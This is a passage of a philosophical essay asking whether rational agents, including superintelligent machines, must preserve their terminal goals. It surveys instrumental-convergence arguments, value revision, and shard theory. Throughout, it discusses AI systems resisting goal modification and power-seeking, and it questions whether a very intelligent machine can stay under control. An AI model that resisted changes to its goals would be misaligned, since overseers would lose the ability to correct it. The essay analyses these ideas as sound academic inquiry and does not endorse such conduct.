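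Critics often say that the argument describes a myopic agent, which would have no reason to refuse a change of goal. But its myopia would have to be extreme, because planning even two steps ahead would normally give it a reason to keep the goal. An agent that short-sighted would probably also lack the ability to rewrite itself. Southan and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on myopia. Marian could plan years ahead, buying ladders and brushes for goals she expects to keep. She ignores future failures to achieve a goal only when she expects to have lost that goal by then.

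Planning further ahead does not protect every part of a goal. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to collect wire and then make the paperclips. It could drop the rule against killing while it collects the wire. If killing would not help it make more paperclips at the next step, it would still carry out the same plan and lose nothing by its original standard. So even on the critics' way of counting, an agent that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to keep a rule that makes no difference within those steps.

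### What the rule about means requires

Philosophers disagree about what exactly the requirement to take the means to one's ends tells people to do. Schroeder, in *Instrumental Mythology*, sets out two readings side by side. With "ought" for the requirement, E for an end and M for a means to it, they are:

Wide scope: ought (if you have end E, take means M)

Narrow scope: if you have end E, then ought (take means M)

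On the narrow reading, anyone who intends an end must intend the means. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* explains that the wide reading instead requires people either to intend the means or not to intend the end. The difference matters when the end is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a man who intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading he must intend the killing, but on the wide reading he may give up his intention to stay in power instead.

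Schroeder uses a shopping example to explain why the wide rule doesn't imply the narrow one. If someone ought to buy milk and the shop has only brand A, she ought to buy brand A. If it also has brand B, she can meet the requirement without buying A. Similarly, a person who can satisfy the wide rule either by taking the means or by dropping the end doesn't have to do either one in particular. An agent that couldn't drop its end could comply only by taking the means.

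The wide reading supports a weaker conclusion than the one Southan and colleagues draw. It allows an agent to drop a goal outright, but not to keep the goal while declining to protect it. Marian may therefore give up on the wall, but the timing matters. At bedtime on Monday she still has the goal and believes that pressing the button is necessary, yet she doesn't intend to press it. The wide rule forbids that combination. If she had stopped caring about the wall at dinner and then ignored the button, she would have broken no rule.

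The wide rule also seems too permissive as a full account of what rationality demands. According to the symmetry objection, it treats every way of removing the conflict as equally good. Marian could also remove it by persuading herself, against all the evidence, that the wall will turn blue by itself, which would make her coherent but hardly rational. Defenders of the wide rule can answer that some other rule forbids wishful thinking. If so, some other rule might also forbid dropping a goal for no reason, and we couldn't determine from the argument about means whether such a rule exists.

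Even if Marian is free to drop the goal at dinner, it is unclear what would lead her to drop it. If she does so deliberately, she presumably decides based on what she wants at the time, and she wants the wall finished. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes this point about a machine that values only paperclips and starts to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. If the machine decides by comparing how many paperclips each choice would produce, it will keep its goal even if no rule forbids dropping it.

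Omohundro and Bostrom were predicting how machines will behave, and an agent can reliably do something that no rule of rationality requires. This limits what can be inferred about a machine's behavior from Southan and colleagues' conclusion. It doesn't refute the conclusion, because they do not predict that machines will abandon their goals.

### Rationality at a time and over time

Southan and colleagues look for a moment at which Marian is irrational. Some philosophers think irrationality can only be found at particular moments. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, who separately defended versions of "time-slice rationality" in 2015, hold that what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. On this view, no basic rule of rationality requires people to keep the same beliefs or goals from one day to the next. Hedden argues partly that it can be unclear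 whether someone today is the same person as someone yesterday, for instance after an imaginary operation that splits one person into two. He thinks we shouldn't have to solve such puzzles to find out what it is rational to believe.

If they are right, Marian's change of goal is not irrational in itself, but they would still ask whether her attitudes and choices on Monday fit together. Hedden adds that people should treat their own attitudes at other times much as they treat the attitudes of other people. Suppose Marian has hired a painter to finish the wall on Tuesday and learns that he will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. As long as she wants the wall to be blue, she has every reason to press it. Her Tuesday self is in the same position as the painter. So time-slice rationality does not help her much, because she has no duty to keep the same goal but her choice on Monday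 is still open to criticism.

Michael Bratman comes closer to saying that dropping a goal can itself be a fault. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions are more than strong desires because they settle what a person will do. Once Marian intends to paint the wall, she can stop deliberating about it, buy the paint and arrange the rest of her week around it. She can plan this way only if her intentions are fairly stable, so a rational person doesn't reopen them without good reason. On this account, Marian might be at fault for dropping the project on a whim at dinner, even though her attitudes never conflict.

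Bratman's argument is harder to apply to a machine's terminal values. Much of it rests on people's limited time and attention, and on their need to coordinate with others and with themselves. A machine that could work out all its plans afresh every second would have less need for stable intentions. Stable intentions also need not be permanent, because people are often right to reconsider when something relevant changes. A rule favoring stable intentions also requires more than taking the means to one's ends, so using it to defend Bostrom's claim would add a premise that the claim was meant to do without.

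Sergio Tenenbaum more directly challenges the search for a single moment of irrationality. As Andreou (2023) reports, he holds that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, because people pursue most ends through actions that take time. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, he gives the example of baking a cake, which takes a while and includes gaps when the baker does nothing towards it. Someone who wants to write a book can take any particular afternoon off without harming the project, but if she takes every afternoon off, she will never write it, and we might not be able to identify the afternoon on which she became irrational.

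If Tenenbaum is right, showing that Marian was never irrational at a particular moment would not show that she was rational over the two days. The timing argument would then be incomplete, but that alone would not show that she was irrational. Unlike the would-be writer, who wants the book throughout, Marian has stopped wanting the wall. To criticise her conduct over the whole period, Tenenbaum would need some limit on when people may revise their ends. In *Rational powers and inaction*, Paul examines what Tenenbaum's theory implies about such limits.

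Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, thinks Tenenbaum's theory is too narrow in another way, because it applies the rules about means only to things a person is already doing. Brunero argues that people can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before they have begun to act on it. If so, Marian could be at fault for ignoring the button on Sunday, before she had opened a tin of paint.

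### What it is to have a goal

Critics of the timing argument often suspect that it isn't about rationality. They think an agent that doesn't mind whether its goal will be achieved doesn't have the goal in the ordinary sense. If an employee told his boss that his goal was to finish a report but that he didn't care whether he finished it, she would think he was misusing the word "goal". Southan and colleagues use the term more broadly, so that a terminal goal need not come with the kind of attachment people have to their deepest values.

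The two sides could be describing different goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to go swimming tonight only if she still feels like it tonight. If her desire disappears in the afternoon, she hasn't lost anything she wanted in the morning. Ronya's goal is probably like this, since most people who look forward to cake don't want to eat it if they no longer feel like it. Gandhi, however, wants people to stay alive even if he stops wanting it.

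Marian's case is confusing because her goal could be of either kind. She may want to paint the wall on Tuesday only if she still feels like it, in which case she has no reason to press the button and Southan and colleagues are right about her. Or she may want the wall to be blue whether or not she still feels like painting, and then she makes a mistake on Monday if she doesn't press the button. The same rule about means applies to both goals.

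This explains much of the dispute but doesn't reconcile the two positions. Southan and colleagues want their conclusion to cover goals in general, but it seems to fail for unconditional ones. Anyone who claims that almost every intelligent agent will protect its goals has to assume that most of these goals are unconditional, which doesn't follow from the agents being intelligent.

AI researchers have no single agreed notion of a goal that would settle whether rationality forbids giving one up. As *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* notes, researchers in planning and other symbolic approaches usually treat a goal as a state of the world to bring about, which a system either achieves or doesn't. Such a system might aim at "enough paper clips" rather than as many as possible. Once it had enough, it might lose nothing by giving up the goal.

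Southan and colleagues also allow that agents may have other reasons to keep their goals. Someone who believes that killing is wrong has a moral reason to refuse Gandhi's pill, and someone whose life would go worse without a goal has a reason of self-interest to keep it. They object that Omohundro and Bostrom can't rely on such reasons, because Omohundro and Bostrom mean their claim to hold for machines with no moral beliefs and no well-being. The machines people are likely to build may still have goals they would protect, but showing this would require evidence about how people build them, and the result would not extend to every possible intelligence.

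### How strong the tendency is

Even if rationality doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its goals, it might make this likely. Gallow tested this idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that preceded his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He treated her utility function as a random draw from all possible ones, assumed she is ideally rational, and asked which choices she would be more likely to make.

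He found that Sia has a bias towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. He also found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards those that give her more options later. He did not find biases towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. By a bias, he means that Sia is more likely to choose an act than some of its alternatives, though she might still be more likely not to choose it.

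An example, which is not Gallow's, shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and choose between two prizes tomorrow, or accept a random new set of desires and choose between two other prizes. The value she now places on each prize is a random number between 0 and 1. If she keeps her desires, she will get the better of the first pair, which is worth 2/3 on average. If she changes them, she is equally likely to pick either of the second pair, so her prize is worth 1/2 on average by her present desires. Keeping her desires is the better choice with probability 17/24, or about 71%. In the remaining cases, the second pair is valuable enough to make the change worthwhile.

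Gallow also describes a case in which keeping a goal would prevent an agent from achieving it. Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want to press the left one again. In ten turns she can press the left button five times, changing her goal at every turn. If she leaves both buttons alone to protect her goal, she will never press the left one.

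Some readers objected that the one-off decisions Gallow starts with leave out the point of instrumental goals, which is to put an agent in a better position later. Gallow replied that he started with easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions. A more serious worry is that random desires may not tell us much about real machines. Gallow acknowledged that training a system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but he set the point aside. His result also doesn't settle the argument about Marian, because he has Sia judge complete futures by her present desires, and Southan and colleagues say rationality doesn't require that.

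In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom needs an answer because he argues that certain actions would promote almost any goal, and that almost any agent therefore has a reason to take them. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and concludes that neither kind supports the claim that almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

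Simple accounts of promotion do have problems. On one account, an action promotes a desire if it makes the desired result more likely than it would have been had the agent acted otherwise. Behrends and DiPaolo, in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, test this with a woman who has three buttons. A and B are each certain to give her what she wants, and C is certain not to. If she presses A but would otherwise have pressed B, pressing A has not made the result more likely, although it seems a perfectly good way to get what she wants. Marian's case avoids this problem because the wall has no chance of being finished unless she presses her button, so on this account she has a reason to press it. But having a reason to do something doesn't make it irrational not to do it, since other reasons may count for more.

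Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue that thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival, which can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set.

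Thorstad is writing about power, and his point applies less directly to goal preservation. Marian might sensibly let the wall go if it were ruining her marriage, but she would be giving up one goal for the sake of others. If we put everything she cares about into a single utility function, she still has a reason to protect that function as a whole. His argument matters more for how far an agent would go. He points out that pursuing something is very different from pursuing it in ways that are catastrophic for others, and that the second needs a much stronger argument. Marian might press a button if it had no downside for her, but still not lock her neighbours in their homes to stop them tampering with it.

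## The view that terminal values can be revised for good reasons

When Ebenezer Scrooge stops caring about money and starts caring about the people around him, he seems to change what he wants for its own sake, and most readers think he is better for it. Scrooge the miser would have counted the change as a loss. If he would have been wrong, we can't always use an agent's current values to judge whether a change is bad for it, and an outsider who altered those values might benefit the agent. The case that he would have been wrong has to rest on ends-rationality rather than the rules about means, because the old Scrooge was very good at getting money.

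Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers Scrooge as an apparent counterexample to what he calls Hume's dilemma, which implies that nobody can learn a new terminal value. According to this argument, if Scrooge had a reason to stop valuing money, then money must have fallen short of some standard he already accepted, and that standard was his real terminal value all along. If he had no reason, the change was arbitrary and he learned nothing. People can learn instrumental values by checking whether they lead to what they ultimately want, but there seems to be nothing to check a terminal value against.

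### Making an end more specific

A follower of Hume can say that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and only discovered a better way to achieve it. Petersen finds this unhelpful because "happiness" is so vague that almost all the reasoning goes into deciding what would count as a happy life. Deciding that looks at least as much like reasoning about the end as like finding a means to it.

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that people can reason about their final ends by making them more specific. Suppose a man wants to be a good father and has to decide whether to take a better-paid job that would keep him away all week. His end is too vague to settle the question. He concludes that being a good father includes being at home for dinner on most evenings, so he turns the job down. Dinner at home is now part of what he takes good fatherhood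 to be, rather than a means to it. On Richardson's account, a specification adds details such as when, where, how or why, and anything that satisfies the new version of the end also satisfies the old one. The father judges the new version by how well it fits with everything else he believes and cares about, and he may adjust those things too. He doesn't need a single highest end by which to judge the others.

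Petersen thinks this offers a way out of the dilemma. Coherence, the mutual fit of an agent's beliefs and goals, can count for or against a specification, but it is too formal to be a further goal that the agent already had. His example is a machine told to maximise paperclips. It has to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, and clips that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper. A goal that both demanded and prohibited the tiny clips would be incoherent, so the machine would have to settle whether they count. Its beliefs also matter, because it can't coherently aim to make clips from a material it thinks doesn't exist.

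This works better for the father, who ends up with a sharper version of what he wanted, than for Scrooge, who ends up wanting something else. Coherence also isn't obviously a reason for Scrooge to reform. If the old Scrooge had any lingering fondness for his nephew, he could have made his values more coherent by getting rid of it.

The philosopher David Schmidtz described another way of reasoning about ends in *Choosing Ends* (1994). People achieve some ends by coming to have other ends. He called the former maieutic ends, after the Greek word for midwifery. For example, a student who wants to settle on a career achieves that end when she comes to care about nursing. She may then want to nurse well for its own sake, not as a means of settling on a career. So her reason for adopting the end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. Hume's dilemma leaves out this possibility because it rests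 on the assumption that whatever justified the new value must be what the person really wanted.

A Humean can accept nearly all of this. The student already wanted to settle on a career, and she chose nursing because it satisfied that desire. The paperclip agent that made honesty a final goal to win a supplier's trust reasoned in much the same way. Schmidtz explains how someone can rationally gain a terminal value, but it would take a stronger argument to show that she can rationally reject the values that guided her choice.

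### Korsgaard on why ends matter

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried to give a stronger argument in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). Humeans usually accept that people ought to take the means to their ends, but deny that reason can tell them which ends to have. Korsgaard replied that if Scrooge merely happens to want money, that is a fact about his psychology, and it is unclear why it should require him to do anything. She argued that a requirement to take the means to his ends makes sense only if something gives those ends authority over him, so anyone who believes in reasons to take means must also believe in reasons that apply to ends.

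She also argued that if a person's end is whatever he most wants when he acts, he can never break the rule about means. A man who says he wants healthy teeth but keeps cancelling his dental appointments would only be showing that he wanted to avoid the drill more. To say that he is breaking the rule, we need to distinguish the end he has committed himself to from the desire he acts on.

Humeans can reply that, on the wide-scope reading, the rule forbids only the combination of having an end and declining the means, so it doesn't require the end to be worth anything. Korsgaard could still ask why an agent should care about avoiding that combination. The question is fair, but it leaves open which ends are good. Korsgaard believed that following it through would lead a person to value humanity, in himself and in others. Petersen cites an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought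 a Caligula could be entirely coherent while trying to fill the world with suffering. If such a person is possible, consistency alone isn't enough to make someone good.

### Learning to love music

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often act for the sake of values they do not yet fully have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value the person is still acquiring. The value of the music can't fully explain why the student goes, because she doesn't yet feel most of it. A desire for a good grade or a cultured image can't fully explain it either, because if that were all she wanted, she would be content to pass for a music lover. She might use such motives to get through a long symphony, while regarding them as poor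 substitutes for a reason she expects to understand later.

Humeans reply that the student is applying a value she already holds. Perhaps she wants deep enjoyment, has noticed that music gives it to other people, and has signed up for the class to get some herself.

We can test this by imagining that she could instead take a chess class that was certain to give her just as much enjoyment. If enjoyment were all she wanted, she should be happy to switch, but the student Callard describes would probably say no, because she wants to love music. The Humean then has to describe her desire more narrowly, as a desire to appreciate whatever music lovers hear in music. This explains why she would refuse the chess class, and why she would be disappointed if the music class left her loving only the applause. But she has very little idea of what she wants under that description, and nearly all the content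 of her later love has to come from the class.

Suppose that at the end of the course she discovers that the music lovers who inspired her were all pretending. If she still valued music only as a means to sharing in what they heard, she would lose interest in it, as the driver lost interest in her car keys. She would more likely keep listening, because by then loving music is a terminal value of hers and no longer depends on the desire that led her to it.

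Humeans can accept this too. They will say that her old desire gave her a reason to take the class, and that the class then caused her to love music without giving her a reason to love it. Callard thinks that the student was working towards this love throughout, and that it justifies her efforts in a way the old desire could not. Both accounts fit everything the student does. To decide between them, we would need someone who has good reason to make a change that her present values count against. The student isn't such a person, because she wants to change. Scrooge might be, but he did not aspire to anything before the ghosts visited him.

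### Choosing for someone who will want different things

Some changes in values look more like corruption than learning. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

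The nobleman judges the future by his current values, as a realistic agent would, and few people would call him irrational. But his precaution would block a change of values that came from wisdom as well as one that came from greed. If he thinks his ideals could be mistaken, he has some reason to leave himself a way out, in case his older self understands something he doesn't. He has to judge whether ageing is more likely to improve his values or to spoil them. On a strictly Humean view, he need only worry that the precaution will stop him from using new information, such as news that the peasants would be better off with money than land.

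He at least has a fair idea of the landowner he may become. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers choices where people lack even that. She argues that having a first child can teach someone what it is like, which no description could, and can also change what they care about most. She compares it to becoming a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but they are judging as vampires. Calculating expected utility requires a number for each outcome, and Paul argues that people can't supply one for an experience when they can't imagine what it would be like. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

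L. A. Paul's problem is most serious when the value of an outcome depends heavily on what it would be like to live through it. It is less serious for Gandhi, who doesn't need to know what being a murderer feels like before he refuses the pill, because he objects to the deaths.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a way to make such choices with numbers. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of their utilities:

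U = w₁ × U_past + w₂ × U_present + w₃ × U_future

The weights add up to 1, and Pettigrew allows people considerable freedom in setting them. Suppose the nobleman knows that his ideals will fade, and he gives his past values no weight, his present values 0.7 and his later values 0.3. He can sign a document giving away all the land or one giving away half. By his present values, giving it all away is worth 10. Giving away half is worth 7, because the poorest families would get land first. By the values he will have as a landowner, giving it all away is worth 0 and giving away half is worth 10.

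| | Present values | Later values | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give away all the land | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Give away half | 7 | 10 | 7.9 |

Judged by his present values alone, he should give everything away. With the weights included, giving away half scores 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.9, compared with 7 for giving everything away, so he should give away half. Giving everything away would score higher again if the weight on his present values were above about 0.77.

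The result also depends on the method used to compare the two sets of numbers. Halving every number in the landowner's column wouldn't change the landowner's preferences, but giving away half would then score 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4, and giving everything away would again score highest. Economists face the same problem when they try to compare how much different people want things. Pettigrew recognises the problem and offers a method for comparing the selves, which his proposal needs.

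These weights would make an agent more willing to accept new goals, but not any goal at all. The paperclip agent, for example, could switch to a utility function that gave every day a perfect score. Keeping its goal was worth 8 over ten days. Switching was worth 0.8 by its present values and 10 by the new ones, which gives 3.56 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent would keep its goal. It would switch only if the weight on its present values fell below about 0.22.

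Pettigrew's method doesn't determine whether the later values are better. Given the same numbers, it produces the same result for a nobleman who will become greedy as for one who will become wise. The nobleman could give less weight to values he considered corrupt, but he would need some standard for identifying them, and Hume's dilemma would apply to that standard too.

### Whether a machine would reconsider its goal

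In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) applies the case for revising ends to machines. He responds to what he calls the finality argument, according to which a rational agent will never change its final goal because no higher goal could justify the change. He thinks the argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes about the world.

Part of his case is that an agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, and that picture can change. Someone who today received an instruction written in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things, would have to decide whether to follow it as its writers meant it or as they would have meant it had they known better. Technical precision doesn't remove the problem, because even the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, which belong to a scientific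 theory that could turn out to be confused.

This argument is persuasive, and it should worry anyone who hopes to control a machine by wording its goal carefully. But it doesn't show that the machine would reject its goal. Totschnig recognises that his opponents can say the goal stays the same in name while the machine learns more about what the goal involves.

He therefore makes a stronger claim. He says a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal is valid only if some value supports it. The machine would ask what value supports making paperclips, and would adopt a goal only if it found such a value. He expects this whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

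Totschnig seems to assume here what he needs to prove. Humeans think a terminal value is one held for no further reason. A machine could understand that people look for justifications of their goals and still not look for one itself. Totschnig also accuses other writers of imagining future machines as versions of today's narrow ones, but the Ethics Blog (2022) raises the worry that he may be projecting a human self-image onto them when he expects them to reflect critically on their purposes.

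Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paperclip machine and the hope of keeping a very intelligent machine under control are unfounded. Petersen is more optimistic. He argues that a machine that had to learn a complicated goal would look for coherence between its own plans and those of its future selves. Since software can be copied, it would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. It would also see itself as continuing its builders' projects, so it would ask why they wanted paperclips and make useful ones. The builders' goals are connected in turn to other people's. Petersen thinks that a machine trying to reconcile all these goals would be doing something very close to ethics.

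The step back to the designers' intentions is the hardest to accept. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that promoted reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise know what its designers had in mind without caring about it. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he adds that his argument might not apply to a goal simple enough to specify without learning. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) still lists how any system could learn its final values among the main philosophical problems for this approach to AI safety.

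The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen see a danger in the capacity that Totschnig describes. In *Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment* (2024), they argue that human-like intelligence includes the ability to make choices that transform one's deepest values. If a machine had this ability, nobody could guarantee that it would keep the values it started with. Blackman, introducing an interview with them in *Existentialist Risk*, describes this as the machine's freedom to reject the values that people have given it. Tubert and Tiehen do not assume that the machine would be following better reasons. Tiehen told the University of Puget Sound that researchers who equate intelligence with rationality leave out a non-rational element essential to human agency. A change that came from that element could make a machine's values worse as easily as better. The ability may also be peculiar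 to human beings, and a machine might match them at every intellectual task without it.

### Reasons that apply whatever an agent values

Parfit thought that some ends are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Without holding any false beliefs, this man would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. If he is irrational, paperclip maximisation might be irrational too. Bostrom replies, in a passage Petersen quotes, that such a man could still be superb at choosing means, and that Bostrom's argument attributes only this kind of rationality to a superintelligence.

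Petersen replies with an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense, who has the same indifference, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that her practical reasoning is incoherent. But then a Humean can explain what is wrong with her, since her plans conflict. Street herself was defending the indifference, and described an imaginary creature that could have it without this conflict.

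Those who believe in reasoned revision need at least one reason that binds an agent whatever its present values are. Scrooge's later gratitude doesn't establish one, since a drug could have produced it too. Humeans need to show that no such reasons exist. Finding an earlier desire behind every change isn't enough, because a sufficiently vague desire will fit any change. They also have to explain the rule about taking means to ends, which seems to apply to everyone regardless of what they value. Their best answer is probably that the rule only governs how people pursue their values and doesn't supply any. Neither side has an argument that the other is bound to accept.

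*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom with Hume on this question, and contrasts him with Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that moral insight might develop from the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Even if they were right about moral insight, predicting that intelligent machines would revise their values in this way requires two further assumptions: that the machines could discover the binding reasons, and that discovering them would change what the machines wanted. A machine might come to believe that it ought to care about people and still pursue its original goal, such as making paperclips.

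*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) discusses four criticisms of the framework. They are based on moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths), goals that refer to themselves, the physicist Max Tegmark's doubt that any goal stays well defined as an agent learns more physics, and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström found all four "far from conclusive", but he thought they justified caution about predicting what a superintelligent machine would want. In a 2021 draft, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he maintained that the standard argument for existential risk from AI had withstood a more recent criticism.

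## The view that minds have no fixed line between terminal and instrumental values

Omohundro, his critics and those who believe in reasoned revision all assume that an agent's terminal values are separate from its plans for achieving them. The driver who wanted chocolate fits this picture, since she put her car keys away as soon as they stopped being useful. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers think the picture describes an idealised agent and fits real minds badly. Unlike the driver, people often keep wanting a means after it has stopped being useful. If the picture does fit real minds badly, an outsider who tries to replace a person's terminal value may not find any single thing to replace.

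### When a means becomes an end

The best-known cases involve money. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because all its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet many people come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill explained this by association. People who keep getting what they want with money come to take pleasure in the money itself. Mill thought people could come to love virtue in the same way, and he wanted them to, because a person who loves it for its own sake is more reliable.

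Mill also described a later stage, in which the desire fades and the habit remains. He said that to strengthen someone's weak will to do right, others must lead that person to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain, until habit takes over.

Mill still believed in a single ultimate end, happiness. He said that people who love money want it "not for the sake of an end, but as part of the end". G. E. Moore attacked this view in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore pointed out that coins can't be part of a pleasant feeling. He accused Mill of having "broken down the distinction between means and ends" on which Mill's theory relied. This damages Mill's claim that people want nothing except happiness, but his observation about misers still holds. The miser has gained a terminal value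 that he didn't have as a young man.

The psychologist Gordon Allport named this process the functional autonomy of motives in 1937. He was arguing against colleagues who traced every adult motive back to a few early drives. A man may first go to sea to earn a living, and decades later long to go back even though he has plenty of money. His need for wages explains how he came to love the sea, but it no longer sustains that love.

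A decision theorist can accept all of this. The sailor's utility function had no term for the sea when he was 20, and it has one now that he is 60. The line between his means and his ends has moved, but it could be sharp at any moment. To show that there is no fixed line, critics need cases in which it is blurred at a single time.

John Dewey argued that terminal and instrumental values are continuous, and that people discover their ends by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a newborn, which at first cries from hunger without aiming at anything. The baby starts crying in order to be fed only after it notices that crying leads to food. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey added that an end, once achieved, becomes a condition of what a person does next, so it is also a means. He borrowed a comic story from Charles Lamb about villagers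 who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get it. Dewey thought it was just as absurd to value any end without regard to the means it requires. McDonald, who writes on Dewey's theory of value, quotes Dewey's remark that the care people give to the means shows how much they value the end.

Critics reply that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for reaching it. The villagers presumably value their houses too, so maximizing expected utility would already rule out burning one down to cook dinner. Some means also do not become part of the end they serve, such as the petrol the driver uses to get to the shop for chocolate.

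In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey argued that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, because those who never do will make poorer use of it as a tool. If he was right, how well something works as a means can depend on whether a person also values it as an end, and an outsider who removed one kind of value would weaken the other.

### Goals that depend on one another

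The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes minds without dividing goals into terminal and instrumental. On his account, people begin with some early values and develop strategies for satisfying them. These strategies harden into values and lead to further strategies. He compares this to the evolution of the genes for chlorophyll, which have changed very little because they came early, other genes came to depend on them, and replacing them would now break too much. A biologist could make some good predictions by treating them as "terminal" genes, which all the others exist to pass on, but preserving them is not a goal of evolution. Ngo thinks we can describe a person's goals in the same way, by identifying which override others and which are easiest to replace.

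This hardening does not always happen. Many people work for years in jobs they never grow to love, and people can love something the first time they try it.

A more serious objection compares the mind to a company whose founders hire staff, who hire more staff, until the founders lose control. If the founders could press a button that stopped the staff from ever gaining influence, they would surely press it. Similarly, suppose that adopting a new goal makes a mind twice as productive but diverts a tenth of its effort. Its old goals then get 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much work as before, so the new goal is worth adopting. But they would get 2 times as much if the mind could do the same work without coming to care about the new goal, and a more capable mind might manage that. Ngo answers that a mind can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company can't hire people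 without letting them affect its culture. This is false for small problems, where a program can calculate the best plan directly from its goal. Whether it is true for large ones is an open question, and the strength of the objection depends on the answer.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes in more detail how such values could form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the AI research centre where Turner worked, explains the mechanism. When someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time she acquires a "shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. A friendship shard might strongly affect how she chooses to spend an evening but hardly affect her choice of pension. Her values are the collection of these influences.

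*Shard theory*, a review that compares the theory with research on human learning, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits learning by conditioning. But the review argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, which could make values less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who reads about factory farming may stop eating meat at home, at work and on holiday at the same time, without a separate reward in each place.

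If many separate influences shape a decision, they may not combine into a utility function. Walasek and Brown (2023) reject the assumption that people measure all options on a common scale of value. They propose that people compare options only with respect to a particular "covering value", which may reflect a current goal or state. They link this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, roughly the result that no method of combining several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

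Suppose Nora is choosing between three flats. She ranks them A, B, C by price; B, C, A by safety; and C, A, B by distance from work. If she compares two flats at a time and prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her overall preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent.

### From saving to thrift

Nora's attitude to money shows how the line between terminal and instrumental values can be unclear. At 25, she saves £400 a month because she is afraid of losing her job. An outsider could easily stop her from saving by convincing her that she had a secure income for life.

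By 35, she packs a lunch and mends her clothes without thinking about security. If someone proved to her that she was safe, she would agree and still pack the lunch the next morning. To stop her, the outsider would have to disrupt her routine, perhaps by getting her a job with a free canteen. She probably wouldn't mind, because packing lunch is now a habit she has no particular wish to keep.

By 45, she admires thrift and dislikes waste. A guaranteed income would lead her to save less, but she would still put away £250 a month. To change that, the outsider would have to change her taste for thrift, as the neighbour's drug changed the driver's taste for chocolate.

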